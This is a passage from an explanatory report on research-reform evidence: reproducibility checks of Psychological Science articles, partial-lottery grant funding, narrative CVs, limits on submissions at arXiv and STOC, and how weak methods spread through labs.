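In a stricter test, Crüwell and colleagues tried to reproduce all the results, rather than a selection, in the 14 research articles in the April 2019 issue of *Psychological Science*. They chose that issue because it was the first in which every research article had an open-data badge. At least three researchers worked on each article without contacting its authors. They rated one article exactly reproducible and three essentially reproducible, with only typing errors or small decimal differences. Six were partially reproducible, one was mostly not reproducible, and three were not reproducible at all.

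| Articles checked | Number | Reproduced without the authors' help | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cognition*, reusable data (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2018) | 35 | 31% | One set of simple results, within 10% |
| *Psychological Science*, badges, 2014–2015 (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) | 25 | 36% | A selection of results |
| Registered reports with data and code (Obels and colleagues) | 36 | 58% | Main results, using the authors' code |
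| *Psychological Science*, badges, April 2019 (Crüwell and colleagues) | 14 | 29% | All results, allowing tiny differences |

The second row comes from *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues, 2021). The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each team defined success differently. The 58% would fall to 34% if it also counted the registered reports without data and code. Software also changes over time, so some of the code that failed for Crüwell and colleagues may have worked in 2019.

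Eight of the 14 articles in the 2019 issue did not provide enough information to reproduce them exactly, usually because the code was missing. The journal was partly to blame, because its guidelines required annotated code for a badge but the form that authors signed did not mention code. The editor, Patricia Bauer, apologised for the discrepancy and changed the form, and several author teams added the missing files. She also pointed out that people share data for other reasons, such as letting colleagues ask new questions of the data, for which the original code may not matter.

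Even perfect reproducibility wouldn't rule out p-hacking. Suppose the researcher with the new teaching method gave pupils two tests, found an improvement on one, and shared only those scores. Others could reproduce the published result without learning about the other test. Open data expose this selection only when researchers share everything they collected, or when a registered plan shows what is missing.

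### From badges to checks

*Psychological Science* stopped offering badges for manuscripts submitted from 1 January 2024 and made open data, materials and analysis scripts compulsory, with exemptions considered case by case (submission guidelines, 2024). Authors must share the earliest digital version of their data, including any observations they later excluded, and scripts that show every step from that version to the published numbers. Each article begins with a statement of what is available and why anything is missing. By 2019 a badge no longer distinguished one article in the journal from another, so its reputational reward had probably already shrunk.

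The journal has also appointed editors for statistics, transparency and rigour, who examine papers after conditional acceptance. Tom Hardwicke, who led the *Cognition* study, was chosen to head the team, according to *Vazire Outlines Goals for Transparency, Diversity in Psychological Science*, from APS, which publishes the journal. Under the guidelines, the team will rerun the analyses of randomly selected papers if it has the capacity. An editor who does these checks described the work in Social Science Space's *A psychologist explains replication and why its not the same as reproducibility* (2025).

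The new rules haven't solved the problem yet. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio organised a check of 64 of the journal's articles from 2024 and 2025, and only 28% of teams could reproduce everything from the raw data. Authors had submitted some of those articles before the rules changed, so the result isn't a clean test of the policy.

Much of the literature still cannot be checked. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, a SCORE paper in *Nature* in April 2026, examined a random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018. Authors made data available for 24% of them, and the SCORE team rebuilt the datasets for another 38 papers from the original sources. Of the 143 datasets the team tested, 54% reproduced the published results precisely and 74% did so at least approximately. Papers from journals that required data sharing did better, but so did papers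 in economics and political science, and differences between fields could explain some of the advantage.

Journals that want to tighten their rules can follow the Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, a voluntary framework from the Center for Open Science. Thousands of journals signed up to the first version, from 2015, but *Consistent and precise description of research outputs* reports that people could not reliably rate whether journals followed it. The 2025 version covers seven research practices, which Corker (2024) lists as study registration, study protocols, analysis plans, materials, data, analytic code and reporting.

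Mellor, Corker and Stewart explain that each practice in the guidelines now has the same three levels. For data, authors at the first level disclose whether the data are available. At the second, they share the data and cite them in the article, and at the third, someone independent certifies that they did so properly. Computational reproducibility is a separate standard, under which someone other than the authors reruns the analysis. A journal could therefore reach the highest level for data without an independent check that the data produce the paper's results.

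## Awarding research grants partly by lottery

Most of the reforms discussed so far depend on journals, but many studies need a grant before they can start. Funders usually ask reviewers to rank applications and then fund as many as they can afford, starting at the top. Under partial randomisation, reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund, and a lottery chooses among some or all of those. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, call this a "modified lottery" and support it by arguing that panels cannot accurately pick out the best proposals.

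### From eligibility check to draw

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery since 2022 to award its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 each. The first step is an eligibility check. Under the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025), applicants must work at postdoctoral level or the equivalent, and they can't apply while they hold an earlier grant from the scheme. Fellows of the Academy then judge whether each application meets a quality threshold. Every application that passes has the same chance in the draw, whatever its quality.

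The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only to break ties. *The experimental research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues) describes its 2019 pilot, for fellowships that sent young researchers abroad. Two panel members scored each proposal. The panels funded the strongest and rejected the weakest without discussion, then met to rank the rest. If a panel couldn't separate proposals at the funding cut-off, staff put the proposals' numbers into capsules and a panel member drew them from a bowl, on video. Of 296 proposals, only 12 went into the draw, and eight of those won. The foundation has since allowed tie-break draws in all its schemes.

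Other funders leave more than this to chance, but less than the British Academy does. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals outright and chooses among the next tier by lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German charity independent of the car company, used both a jury and a lottery to choose winners from the same pool. For its first draw, in 2017, it received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury approved 17 of them. Staff then put all 85 fundable applications, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew another 17.

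### Reviewer disagreement and the cost of competing

Supporters of lotteries point out that reviewers often disagree about which proposals are good. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, cite six studies that found low to moderate agreement, including one by Pier and colleagues (2018) on applications to NIH. Adrian Barnett, a statistician helping to evaluate the British Academy's lottery, gives Australian figures on how much depends on which reviewers an applicant gets: 9% of proposals always won funding, 29% sometimes did and 61% never did (*Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, 2025). If a funder could afford 20 grants for every 100 such proposals, about 11 of the 20 would go to applicants who might have lost with different reviewers. On this view, ordinary review already contains a lottery,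 and an open draw has the advantage that nobody's prejudices can affect it.

Simsek and colleagues also report an experiment on how much reviewers learn from full proposals. The Dutch Research Council ran it in 2018, in the first round of a competition for €800,000 awards in the social sciences and humanities. Fifty-eight regular panellists assessed the 182 applications as usual. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panellists, whose scores did not affect the outcome. Twenty of them, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other 21 saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary.

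If full proposals contain useful information, shadow panellists who read them should agree more often with the regular panel. When both panellists had the full proposals, they agreed on which of two applications was better 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% when the shadow panellist had only the summaries and 50% expected from tossing a coin. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Even when both panellists had read the full proposals, their scores for the proposed research alone put two applications in the same order only 53.4% of the time.

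The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from reading the proposals. It also covered only the first round, before outside experts would normally comment, and the shadow panellists may have taken less care because their scores did not affect any decisions. A panel's judgement may still be useful when its members disagree, since averaging several opinions removes some of the noise. Simsek and colleagues note that some studies found sizable correlations between panels' scores and the later impact of the research, while others found moderate to weak ones. The evidence for shorter applications is therefore better than the evidence for replacing reviewers, and a funder could shorten its forms without holding a lottery.

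The second argument for lotteries is that competing for grants takes up so much of researchers' time. Simsek and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists at top US universities spent about 19% of their research time writing grant proposals. They also cite an estimate by Gross and Bergstrom (2019) that the effort spent on unfunded proposals equals the total scientific value of the funded research. Barnett mentions a $25,000 fellowship that attracted 160 applications. That is about $156 per application, so if each took even a day to write, the applicants' combined time was probably worth more than the fellowship.

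When reviewers rank applications, any improvement might move one above another, so applicants have a reason to keep polishing. If funders instead draw lots among all applications that pass a threshold, more polishing doesn't help once an application is clearly above it. But a lottery may attract more applicants. If applications rise by 70%, as they did at the British Academy, each must take about 41% less work to keep the total work the same.

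A German foundation that funds new ideas in higher education avoids much of this work by holding the draw before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes the foundation's 2024 round, in which applicants submitted 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 and invited full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 to fund. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost everyone involved €4.19 million in working time, compared with €13.13 million if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. The second figure is hypothetical, because it relies on applicants' answers about whether they would have written a full proposal without the draw. The foundation also turned away more than 90% of the eligible ideas before any reviewer had judged them.

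### Who applies and who wins at the British Academy

Before the lottery, the British Academy received about 600 applications in each round. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports 1,702 applications in the first two lottery rounds, 32% more than in the previous year. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports over 1,100 in the latest round and puts the total increase at about 70%. It also says about 60% of applicants pass the threshold in each round, though Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, had put the figure at about 50% three months earlier.

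Shah had expected the lottery to change who won grants, but not who applied. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), Shah says that people who had previously ruled themselves out were now applying. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...?*, tested this using a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in applications to the small grants and subtracted the change in applications to two of the Academy's fellowship programmes, which did not use the lottery. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all three schemes equally, such as a shortage of research money. They estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

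Applications rose by more than the estimate, from roughly 1,300 a year to more than 2,200 at the latest rate. Some of the increase may have had other causes, or the estimate may be lower because it averages in earlier rounds, when the increase was smaller. The comparison also can't rule out causes that affected only the small grants, such as publicity about the trial.

More diverse applicants would produce more diverse winners even if selection stayed the same. The last column of the table shows the share of awards each group would have received if the applicants had changed but the ratio of the group's awards to its applications had not.

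| Group | Applications, before and after | Awards, before and after | Awards expected from the change in applicants alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British (British Academy) | 13%, 19% | 11%, 17% | 16% |
| Black or Black British (British Academy) | 3%, 4% | 2%, 3% | 3% |
| All non-white (Times Higher Education) | 25%, 35% | 19%, 34% | 27% |

For Asian researchers, nearly all the increase in awards came from the increase in applications. For non-white researchers as a whole, the change in applicants explains only about half of the increase. The rest could have come from replacing a ranking with a pass mark, or from luck in the draws. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, although they cover different periods and may define the groups differently. Neither source reports a significance test.

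The evidence on institutions is weaker. The Academy reports first awards to researchers at several universities, including Abertay and Dundee. But the share of awards going to independent scholars and researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%, which could be chance. Applications from this group did not change. Ken Emond of the Academy says in SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* that the split between men and women stayed at about 50/50.

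### How much the draw itself can change

A draw can't favour any group among the applications that enter it, but it doesn't correct bias in how reviewers chose those applications. NERC (2025) compared about 605 applications made under its lottery scheme in 2023 and 2024 with the same number made under the schemes it replaced. The success rate of white applicants was about 16 percentage points higher than that of other applicants under the old schemes, and about 9 points higher under the new one. NERC calculates that a more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so luck accounted for part of the improvement. Differences by sex and disability also narrowed, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

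NERC also calculated that a lottery among all fundable proposals, instead of only the second tier, would have done little to close the gaps. This is because reviewers had already decided which proposals were fundable. The result is less discouraging for the British Academy, because the larger change there was in who applied.

At the Volkswagen Foundation, by contrast, more grants went to women, early-career researchers and small fields, although the applicants' demographic profile stayed largely the same, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) by DORA, a campaign to reform research assessment. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that women received one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, the same as their share of applicants.

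The jury didn't know who had written the proposals, so prejudice against women's names probably didn't cause the earlier gap. Knoke's explanation is that the draw helped early-career researchers, a larger proportion of whom are women. But the foundation also doubled the number of grants when it introduced the lottery, which might have helped less experienced applicants even if the jury had chosen all the winners.

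### Fairness, bluntness and prestige

Opponents say that science should reward merit, and that a funder unable to justify its choices has failed to do its job. Debate among reviewers also helps maintain standards, and some of that debate is lost if they only have to agree on a pass mark. Bendiscioli and colleagues list further worries, including that applicants will take less trouble over their proposals and that the public will lose confidence in expert judgement.

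For *Sceptics and champions*, published in 2025, Davies and Ingram asked people who had just been through a partial lottery what they thought of it. The University of Leeds had used the lottery to distribute money for projects to improve its research culture. Reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications. Six applications passed all the questions and received funding directly. Another six failed one of the less important questions and went into a draw, but the university had enough money left for only one of them.

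Twelve of the 31 applicants the researchers contacted replied. Four were not at all convinced by the case for the lottery, three were somewhat convinced, and four were mostly or totally convinced. Three said the lottery had made them less keen to apply. One called the method "pot luck" and thought it unfair to careful applicants. Others objected that a draw cannot give extra weight to a team that faces more disadvantage, and that yes-or-no scoring might let weak proposals through. One reviewer was unhappy that some proposals they considered merely good enough won, while the ones they had thought strongest did not.

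The study drew 12 replies and covered one grant awarded by lot, so it is better evidence of how people react to the idea than of a lottery's effects. Still, it identified problems that a funder could fix. Some applicants couldn't tell from their rejection letters whether they had failed the threshold or lost the draw. Most of the seven reviewers who replied said the new system had not saved them time, and the others weren't sure. Reviewers still had to read each application closely, and many added optional comments.

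Applicants have been more favourable elsewhere. New Zealand's Health Research Council has held draws since 2013, according to a catalogue from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). A proposal enters a draw for a grant of NZ$150,000 if most of its reviewers agree both that the research could be transformative and that the proposal is exploratory but viable. In a survey of applicants that Barnett cites, 63% found randomisation acceptable and 25% did not, with more support among those who had won. Bendiscioli and colleagues mention that respondents were sceptical about using it for larger grants that weren't aimed at innovative work. Applicants to the German scheme that draws before peer review were almost evenly split between preferring that method and preferring an ordinary competition. They liked the reduced workload, but only about 35% thought the lottery was fairer.

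A lottery could also make a grant less useful to the winner's career. In an early survey, 48% of the Volkswagen grant holders who responded thought partial randomisation could harm recipients' reputations. The foundation didn't tell winners whether they had been chosen by the jury or by lottery. One winner, the engineer Gerhard Fischerauer, said in 2022 that colleagues at the University of Bayreuth did not care how a funder chose its winners. But Dagmar Simon, who evaluated the scheme, thinks the foundation's high reputation protected its winners and that the outcome might have been different with a less well-known funder.

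The Swiss foundation, by contrast, tells applicants when a draw decided the outcome. In its letters to the losers, it explains that it would have funded their proposals if it had had more money. Shah says that British Academy applicants can tell their departments that they passed the quality test. Since winners and losers in a draw have met the same standard, an employer that wants to reward merit should give both the same credit. Employers that count grant income would be rewarding luck. A moderator at Leeds asked whether it would be fair to cite such grants in a promotion case.

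Lotteries do not always increase the number of applications. The Swiss foundation saw no rise after its pilot, in which only 4% of proposals entered a draw, and Leeds received 32 applications, down from 35 the year before. Applications may rise only when the lottery clearly improves the chances of researchers who would expect to lose under a ranking. If so, funders would face a trade-off, because the design that attracts the most new applicants would also give reviewers the most to read.

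### What happened to the research

The Volkswagen Foundation has the most direct evidence on whether lotteries pick worse projects. According to Knoke, 60% of the projects chosen by the jury and 60% of those chosen by lot produced publications. DORA reports that patents, later funding and career effects were also very similar. Projects selected by both the jury and the lottery counted as the jury's, so the comparison was between the jury's favourites and other fundable proposals. This suggests that the jury added little by choosing favourites after it had rejected the weak proposals. However, the comparison covered only 117 grants, so a difference of 15 percentage points in publication rates could easily have gone undetected. The projects were also deliberately risky, which may have made them unusually hard to rank.

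The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) gives the newest figures from its lottery trial. The Academy awarded 456 Small Research Grants that year. In monitoring the scheme, it found an average of 2.5 publications per award and more than £17 in further funding for every £1 it spent. The report doesn't give matching figures for grants awarded before the lottery or for applicants who lost the draw, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the lottery did better or worse than ranking.

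Comparing winners with losers would be a good test of whether the grants help researchers, because chance alone separates the two groups. The Swiss foundation plans such a comparison, but it would not show whether reviewers could have picked better winners. To test that, a funder could ask reviewers to rank all the applications that pass, ignore the ranking in the draw, and check years later whether higher-ranked winners did better research. Stafford, Rombach and Hind (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, warn that randomised trials of lottery funding may be less practical and more expensive than they first appear, largely because they need big samples.

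No funder appears to have asked experts to judge the finished research without telling them how its funding was awarded, or to have checked whether findings from lottery-funded projects replicate more or less often than others. Simulated lotteries can't answer these questions without data from real projects. No one appears to have measured whether promotion committees give less credit for a grant won by lottery. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see the results of grants that can last two years. Some of the research funded through the trial may not be finished until about 2030.

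## Narrative CVs and limits on how many papers count

Reviewers have to judge applicants before a funder ranks applications or draws lots, and a publication list lets them do it quickly. Varga and Kaltenbrunner (2024), in *Narrative CVs*, explain that reviewers count papers and look for well-known journals because this makes very different people easier to compare. But a researcher who spent three years building a dataset that a whole field uses may have only one paper from that work, and will look weaker on such a list than a colleague with eight minor papers.

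Narrative CVs, which are written in prose, and limits on how many papers count are both meant to make that list matter less.

### What a narrative CV asks for

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, uses a format called the Résumé for Research and Innovation, which has four parts (UKRI, 2022). In the first, applicants describe the ideas, tools, methods or knowledge they have produced. UKRI's *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)* gives datasets and software as examples, alongside publications. The second covers how applicants have helped other people develop, which could include supervision and mentoring, according to the University of Reading's *Resume for researchers (R4RI)*. The third covers service to other researchers, such as peer review, and the fourth covers benefits to people outside research, such as patients.

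The funder sets a word limit, so a scientist with 80 papers gets no more room than one with eight. A scientist who has never trained anyone will find the second part hard to fill. The format can't make reviewers value mentoring or software, but it does put that work in front of them.

Some funders also remove the information that reviewers used to rely on. In 2022 the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) replaced the publication list with three short accounts of major achievements, supported by a limited number of cited works. According to a presentation by the Dutch Research Council (NWO, 2022), the council doesn't want full publication lists, total numbers of papers or journal metrics.

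### Which studies measured decisions

Narrative CVs spread before anyone had tested them much. *Promoting narrative CVs to improve research evaluation* (Bordignon, Chaignon and Egret, 2023) reviewed 28 opinion pieces but only seven experiments. Larger studies have followed. *Development of a Bayesian Thurstonian Model for Analysing Ranking Data* (Tal-Perry, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from a randomised trial at the University of Cambridge. SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), written by outside consultants, examines the Swiss format. *RoRI NARRATIVES project* (Varga and Kaltenbrunner, 2025) describes observations of grant panels.

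The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) also held interviews and focus groups before deciding whether to use the format. They appear in *Narrative CV* (2026), a catalogue of studies from CoARA, a coalition of organisations that want to reform research assessment.

| Study | Size | Evidence on decisions | Evidence on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge trial (Tal-Perry and colleagues) | 13 recruitments, 172 applicants, 37 panel members by September 2025 | Rankings of real applicants, with the CV format assigned at random | Interviews |
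| Swiss evaluation (SNSF) | 6,756 CVs; 2,004 applicants, 996 external reviewers and 175 panel members surveyed | Contents of CVs compared with funding results | Surveys and 27 interviews |
| Grant panels (Varga and Kaltenbrunner) | 12 meetings of six panels at three funders | Observed discussions, with no panels using ordinary CVs | Interviews |
| NIHR study | 15 documents and six groups of people | None | Interviews and focus groups |

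### The Cambridge recruitment trial

The Cambridge trial covers postdoctoral jobs in science and engineering. Applicants send a standard CV, a narrative CV in the UK format and a cover letter. Each panel member first sees only one CV per applicant, chosen at random, and ranks the applicants without consulting colleagues. On a panel of four, two members would judge an applicant from the standard CV and two from the narrative one. The panel members then see both CVs, rank everyone again and continue recruiting as normal. Because panels assess the same applicants in both formats, the trial largely avoids the selection effects that affect most studies of reforms.

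Applicants generally ranked higher when panel members saw their narrative CV. This average advantage would disappear if every applicant used one, because one person can only move up a ranking if another moves down. Differences between groups would still matter. Ciampi, Ioppolo and colleagues report in *Narrative CVs may be limited in shifting dimensions of research culture* that men gained more from the format than women, who ranked lower with a narrative CV than with a standard one.

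By November 2025 the trial had reached 16 recruitments and 184 applicants. According to DORA's *Building the evidence base for narrative CVs* (2025), the newer figures suggested that switching to narrative CVs helped men, white applicants and applicants from the Global South. Two months earlier, the team had found no evidence of a benefit for non-white applicants from the Global South. All the results for particular groups are provisional, because a few more recruitments could change them. Even so, the finding that the format may have helped men conflicts with supporters' hope that it would make recruitment fairer.

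Of the 17 panel members whose views the team reported, 11 said the format had not changed their rankings, three said it had changed them slightly and three said it had changed them. For *Exploring the use of Résumé for Research and Innovation Narrative CVs*, Ioppolo, Hampton and colleagues interviewed 12 candidates and 12 panel members after a pilot with five recruitments. The candidates' most common complaint was that they couldn't find achievements for all four parts of the CV. Someone applying for a first research job has had little time to mentor anyone, and the scientist who is hiring usually wants particular technical skills.

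The trial has other limits. Tal-Perry and colleagues report that only 36 of the pilot's 148 applicants sent the narrative CV that the advertisement asked for, so the comparison covers people willing to write one. Some of them treated the two CVs as complementary and left important information out of the narrative version. The rankings also don't measure whether the people who moved up would do better research. Ciampi (2025) reports in *Rethinking Academic Recruitment* that the team now aims for 25 recruitments instead of the 40 it once planned, and that the project ends in February 2027.

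### Swiss applications and grant panels

The Swiss consultants couldn't assign CVs at random, so they compared what applicants wrote with who won funding. They searched the accounts of achievements for anything beyond research itself, such as service, public engagement or career history. Such contributions appeared in 45% of funded proposals and 48% of unfunded ones. The consultants reasonably concluded that applicants lose nothing by mentioning them. But applicants gained nothing either, even though the format was supposed to give credit for this work.

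Panels may have ignored these contributions. Alternatively, applicants with fewer papers may have mentioned them more often, and the panels may have counted them as compensation for a shorter record. The figures don't show which explanation is right. Also, much of what the search found was personal history, such as a career break. Only about 15% of proposals in either group mentioned a contribution to the wider research community.

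Most applicants used the new format to present papers, and journal articles made up 77% of the works they cited. Datasets and software were not among the 14 most common types, so each accounted for at most about 0.5% of citations. Applicants may have described some in the text or listed them as "other", however. Several applicants thought that every achievement needed a publication to support it, and one was afraid to include mentoring in case it suggested a lack of scientific achievements. The consultants had no comparable figures from the old CVs, so they couldn't tell whether applicants now mention broader work more often.

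People with more power over decisions were less likely to find the format useful. Among external reviewers, who send in written reports, 73% found it useful, compared with 37% of panel members, who score and rank the proposals. Among the research councillors on the panels, 19% did. Between 17% and 25% of those invited answered the surveys, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

Varga and Kaltenbrunner observed some of these panels. In a Swiss science panel, a reviewer gave an applicant a lower score for presenting collaboration, rather than publications, as an achievement. After the panel discussed this, another reviewer described the applicant as a "team player" and offered to raise the score. Supporters want this kind of change, but that reviewer added that the panel could interpret being a team player "positively or negatively".

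The Dutch panel did the opposite. *Taming complexity* (Kaltenbrunner, Woods and Varga, 2024) also examines this panel's grant, which sends early-career researchers in the social sciences and humanities abroad. The council had told reviewers not to judge papers by the journal's prestige. The reviewers named no journals in the first round, but in the second, one reviewer twice praised applicants for publishing in prestigious journals. When an official objected, the reviewer made a disapproving gesture and kept looking for one of the papers.

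Reviewers supported narrative CVs more when they agreed with their purpose, such as helping "hidden champions" tell their stories, than when they saw them as a procedure to follow. Stroobants (2025) reviewed evaluations by funders and universities in *Everything (we think) we know about narrative CVs* and similarly concluded that the format gives people room to describe broader contributions, but that reviewers may not reward these contributions without better guidance and training.

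### Reviewers who look up the papers anyway

If a funder removes the publication list, reviewers can find another one online. One Swiss panel member told the consultants, "First thing you do, Google Scholar, everybody." Luxembourg's national research fund, FNR, reports in *Feedback from applicants and reviewers (2021–2023) and what we're researching next* that about 70% of reviewers surveyed in 2023 had checked applicants' claims online, most often their publications, education and career history.

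Some of this is reasonable, because looking up a paper is one way to check an applicant's claims. A Dutch critic complained in Times Higher Education's *Open science 'has turned Dutch research funding into lottery'* that applicants make "claims that can't be checked". But different sources can give different pictures of the same researcher, and Google Scholar displays citation counts, which the funders wanted reviewers to ignore. The consultants recommended that Swiss reviewers use only ORCID, a service where researchers keep a record of their own work. Applicants would then at least know what reviewers were looking at.

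Applicants can also include numbers in the narrative itself. Bandola-Gill (2024) gave assessors mock CVs in both formats, based on real researchers, and asked them to choose someone for a fellowship while thinking aloud. According to a summary from the Society for Research into Higher Education, assessors generally thought numbers strengthened a narrative CV, so an applicant who can no longer list 40 papers might instead state that they have published 40.

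### Extra work, confident writing and AI

In the Luxembourg survey for 2023, 75% of applicants said the narrative profile took longer to write than a traditional CV, and most of these said it took over 20% longer. Some of this extra time is needed only once, and Swiss applicants said writing one became easier after the first attempt. The Swiss foundation tells applicants they can reuse a CV with small changes, but most of those interviewed still thought they should tailor it to each grant.

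More than half of Swiss panel members found the new CVs slower to assess, partly because they were searching for missing publications, but only 7% of Cancer Research UK's reviewers said the same of its format. The NIHR study recommended not requiring a narrative CV from every co-applicant, which would save work for large teams.

Critics also worry that prose rewards people who are good at selling themselves. David Ellis (2026), in *Is the narrative CV dead already*, argues that the narrative CV gives the most room to people with long careers and large networks, even if they have no ideas. The Swiss survey gives this only limited support. Senior applicants were less satisfied with the format than junior ones. Among those more than 15 years past their PhD, 30% called it insufficient, compared with 16% of those within five years. But some panel members thought that early-career applicants often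 used it badly and that a bad narrative CV does more harm than a bad ordinary one.

Open boasting doesn't seem to help. The consultants found little promotional language in the Swiss CVs, and positive language was about as common in funded proposals (6%) as in unfunded ones (7%). Varga and Kaltenbrunner saw reviewers object when an applicant claimed to have invented a new field.

Hesitant writing may be a bigger problem than boasting. In *Writing and reviewing narrative CVs*, Frith, Hutton and colleagues (2026) asked 55 reviewers to rate 27 narrative CVs by researchers from underrepresented groups. Some of these groups used fewer words that conveyed agency or certainty, and reviewers gave CVs with fewer of these words lower ratings for expertise, success and leadership. Someone who writes "I led the project" may therefore do better than someone who writes "I was involved in the project",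 even if they did the same work. But the sample was small, and the more confident writers may have had stronger records. The study also had no standard CVs from the same people, so it can't show that narrative CVs make bias worse.

A language model can make hesitant prose sound confident in seconds. This could reduce the disadvantage that Frith and colleagues found and save applicants much of the extra work. But well-written prose would then reveal little about the applicant. At the meeting DORA summarised, participants suggested that a coherent, reflective account of a career could be evidence of scientific independence. That suggestion makes little sense if a model may have written the account. Reviewers would have to rely more on claims they could check against outside sources.

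No study appears to have measured any of this. CoARA lists the effect of language models as a possible topic for research. The Swiss finding that applicants rarely boast comes from CVs submitted in 2022 and 2023, so it may not hold for newer ones.

### Limiting submissions

Limits on the number of papers don't require reviewers to learn a new way of reading. Journals, conferences and archives can limit how many papers each person submits, while employers and funders can limit how many they consider. Only the limits set by employers and funders directly change what earns credit.

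On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the main server for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

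Submissions then rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). Submissions had doubled in two years, growing about 3% a month, and that trend would have produced about 41,500. One month isn't enough to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen even more without it, but any reduction was too small to show in the total. Few people finish more than two papers a month, and co-authors can presumably take turns to submit. The limit also leaves the rewards for publishing unchanged, so prolific authors still have reason to post papers elsewhere.

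STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will let authors submit at most five papers in 2027. To test understanding, it also requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI.

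The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, more than twice the roughly 800 that each of the previous two editions drew. A limit of five could not have prevented this if most of the growth came from people submitting one or two papers. The video may matter more, because an author who can't explain a proof risks public embarrassment. Publishing the names adds to that risk, but it could also help well-known researchers if reviewers trust them more. The conference has not taken place yet, so there is no evidence on whether the rules improve what it accepts.

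### Limiting what employers and funders consider

The Dutch Research Council calls its approach "N-best". Reviewers focus on a few works instead of a full list, so splitting one study into three papers does little to help an applicant.

Even under such a limit, scientists benefit from writing more papers because they have more to choose from. If each paper has a 10% chance of being outstanding, a scientist who has written five papers has a 41% chance of having at least one outstanding paper to show, while a scientist who has written 15 has a 79% chance. The limit removes the reward only for papers that could never be among an author's best. If reviewers are impressed by surprising results, someone who runs many small studies will also have more striking false positives to choose from.

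A group of faculty in theoretical computer science has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) sets out the proposal. If AI can write a proof, a long list of proofs no longer shows how much a candidate knows, but an hour of questions about three of them still might.

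The rule would be hardest on people at the start of their careers. A candidate whose papers all date from after July 2026 could present only three, while an older candidate could present three plus everything written before that date. This difference will shrink with time. The proposal is only a recommendation, so a department can still ignore it and hire the candidate with the most papers.

A limit of three papers also affects which work people choose to do. Most candidates would pick their most original papers and leave out a careful replication or a registered report with a null result. Such a paper adds one to the total on a full publication list, but under a strict limit it may add nothing unless the committee asks for evidence of checking results as well as making discoveries.

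## Whether reforms improve research or only the published record

A hiring committee chooses who will run a laboratory and train students, whether it reads three of a candidate's papers or thirty. Journal reforms do not address that choice. Registered reports and open-data rules may keep false findings out of print while most laboratories work as before. Supporters expect these reforms to improve research itself, because researchers have more reason to do careful work when it is easier to publish. Changes in hiring take decades to affect a field's methods, and no trial runs that long, so much of the evidence on this dispute comes from simulations.

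### How poor methods spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that research methods evolve by a process like natural selection. Labs differ in their methods, some methods produce more papers, and students learn methods from their supervisors. If the labs that publish most also place the most students in permanent jobs, their methods become more common. This can happen even if no researcher responds to incentives or knows about them. For example, a supervisor who honestly believes that 20 participants are enough may publish often and pass that belief on to students.

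Smaldino and McElreath's best evidence comes from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. Power showed no sign of improving over the period, even though the psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that most psychology studies were too small. This fits their theory, but tight budgets or poor statistical training could also have kept samples small.

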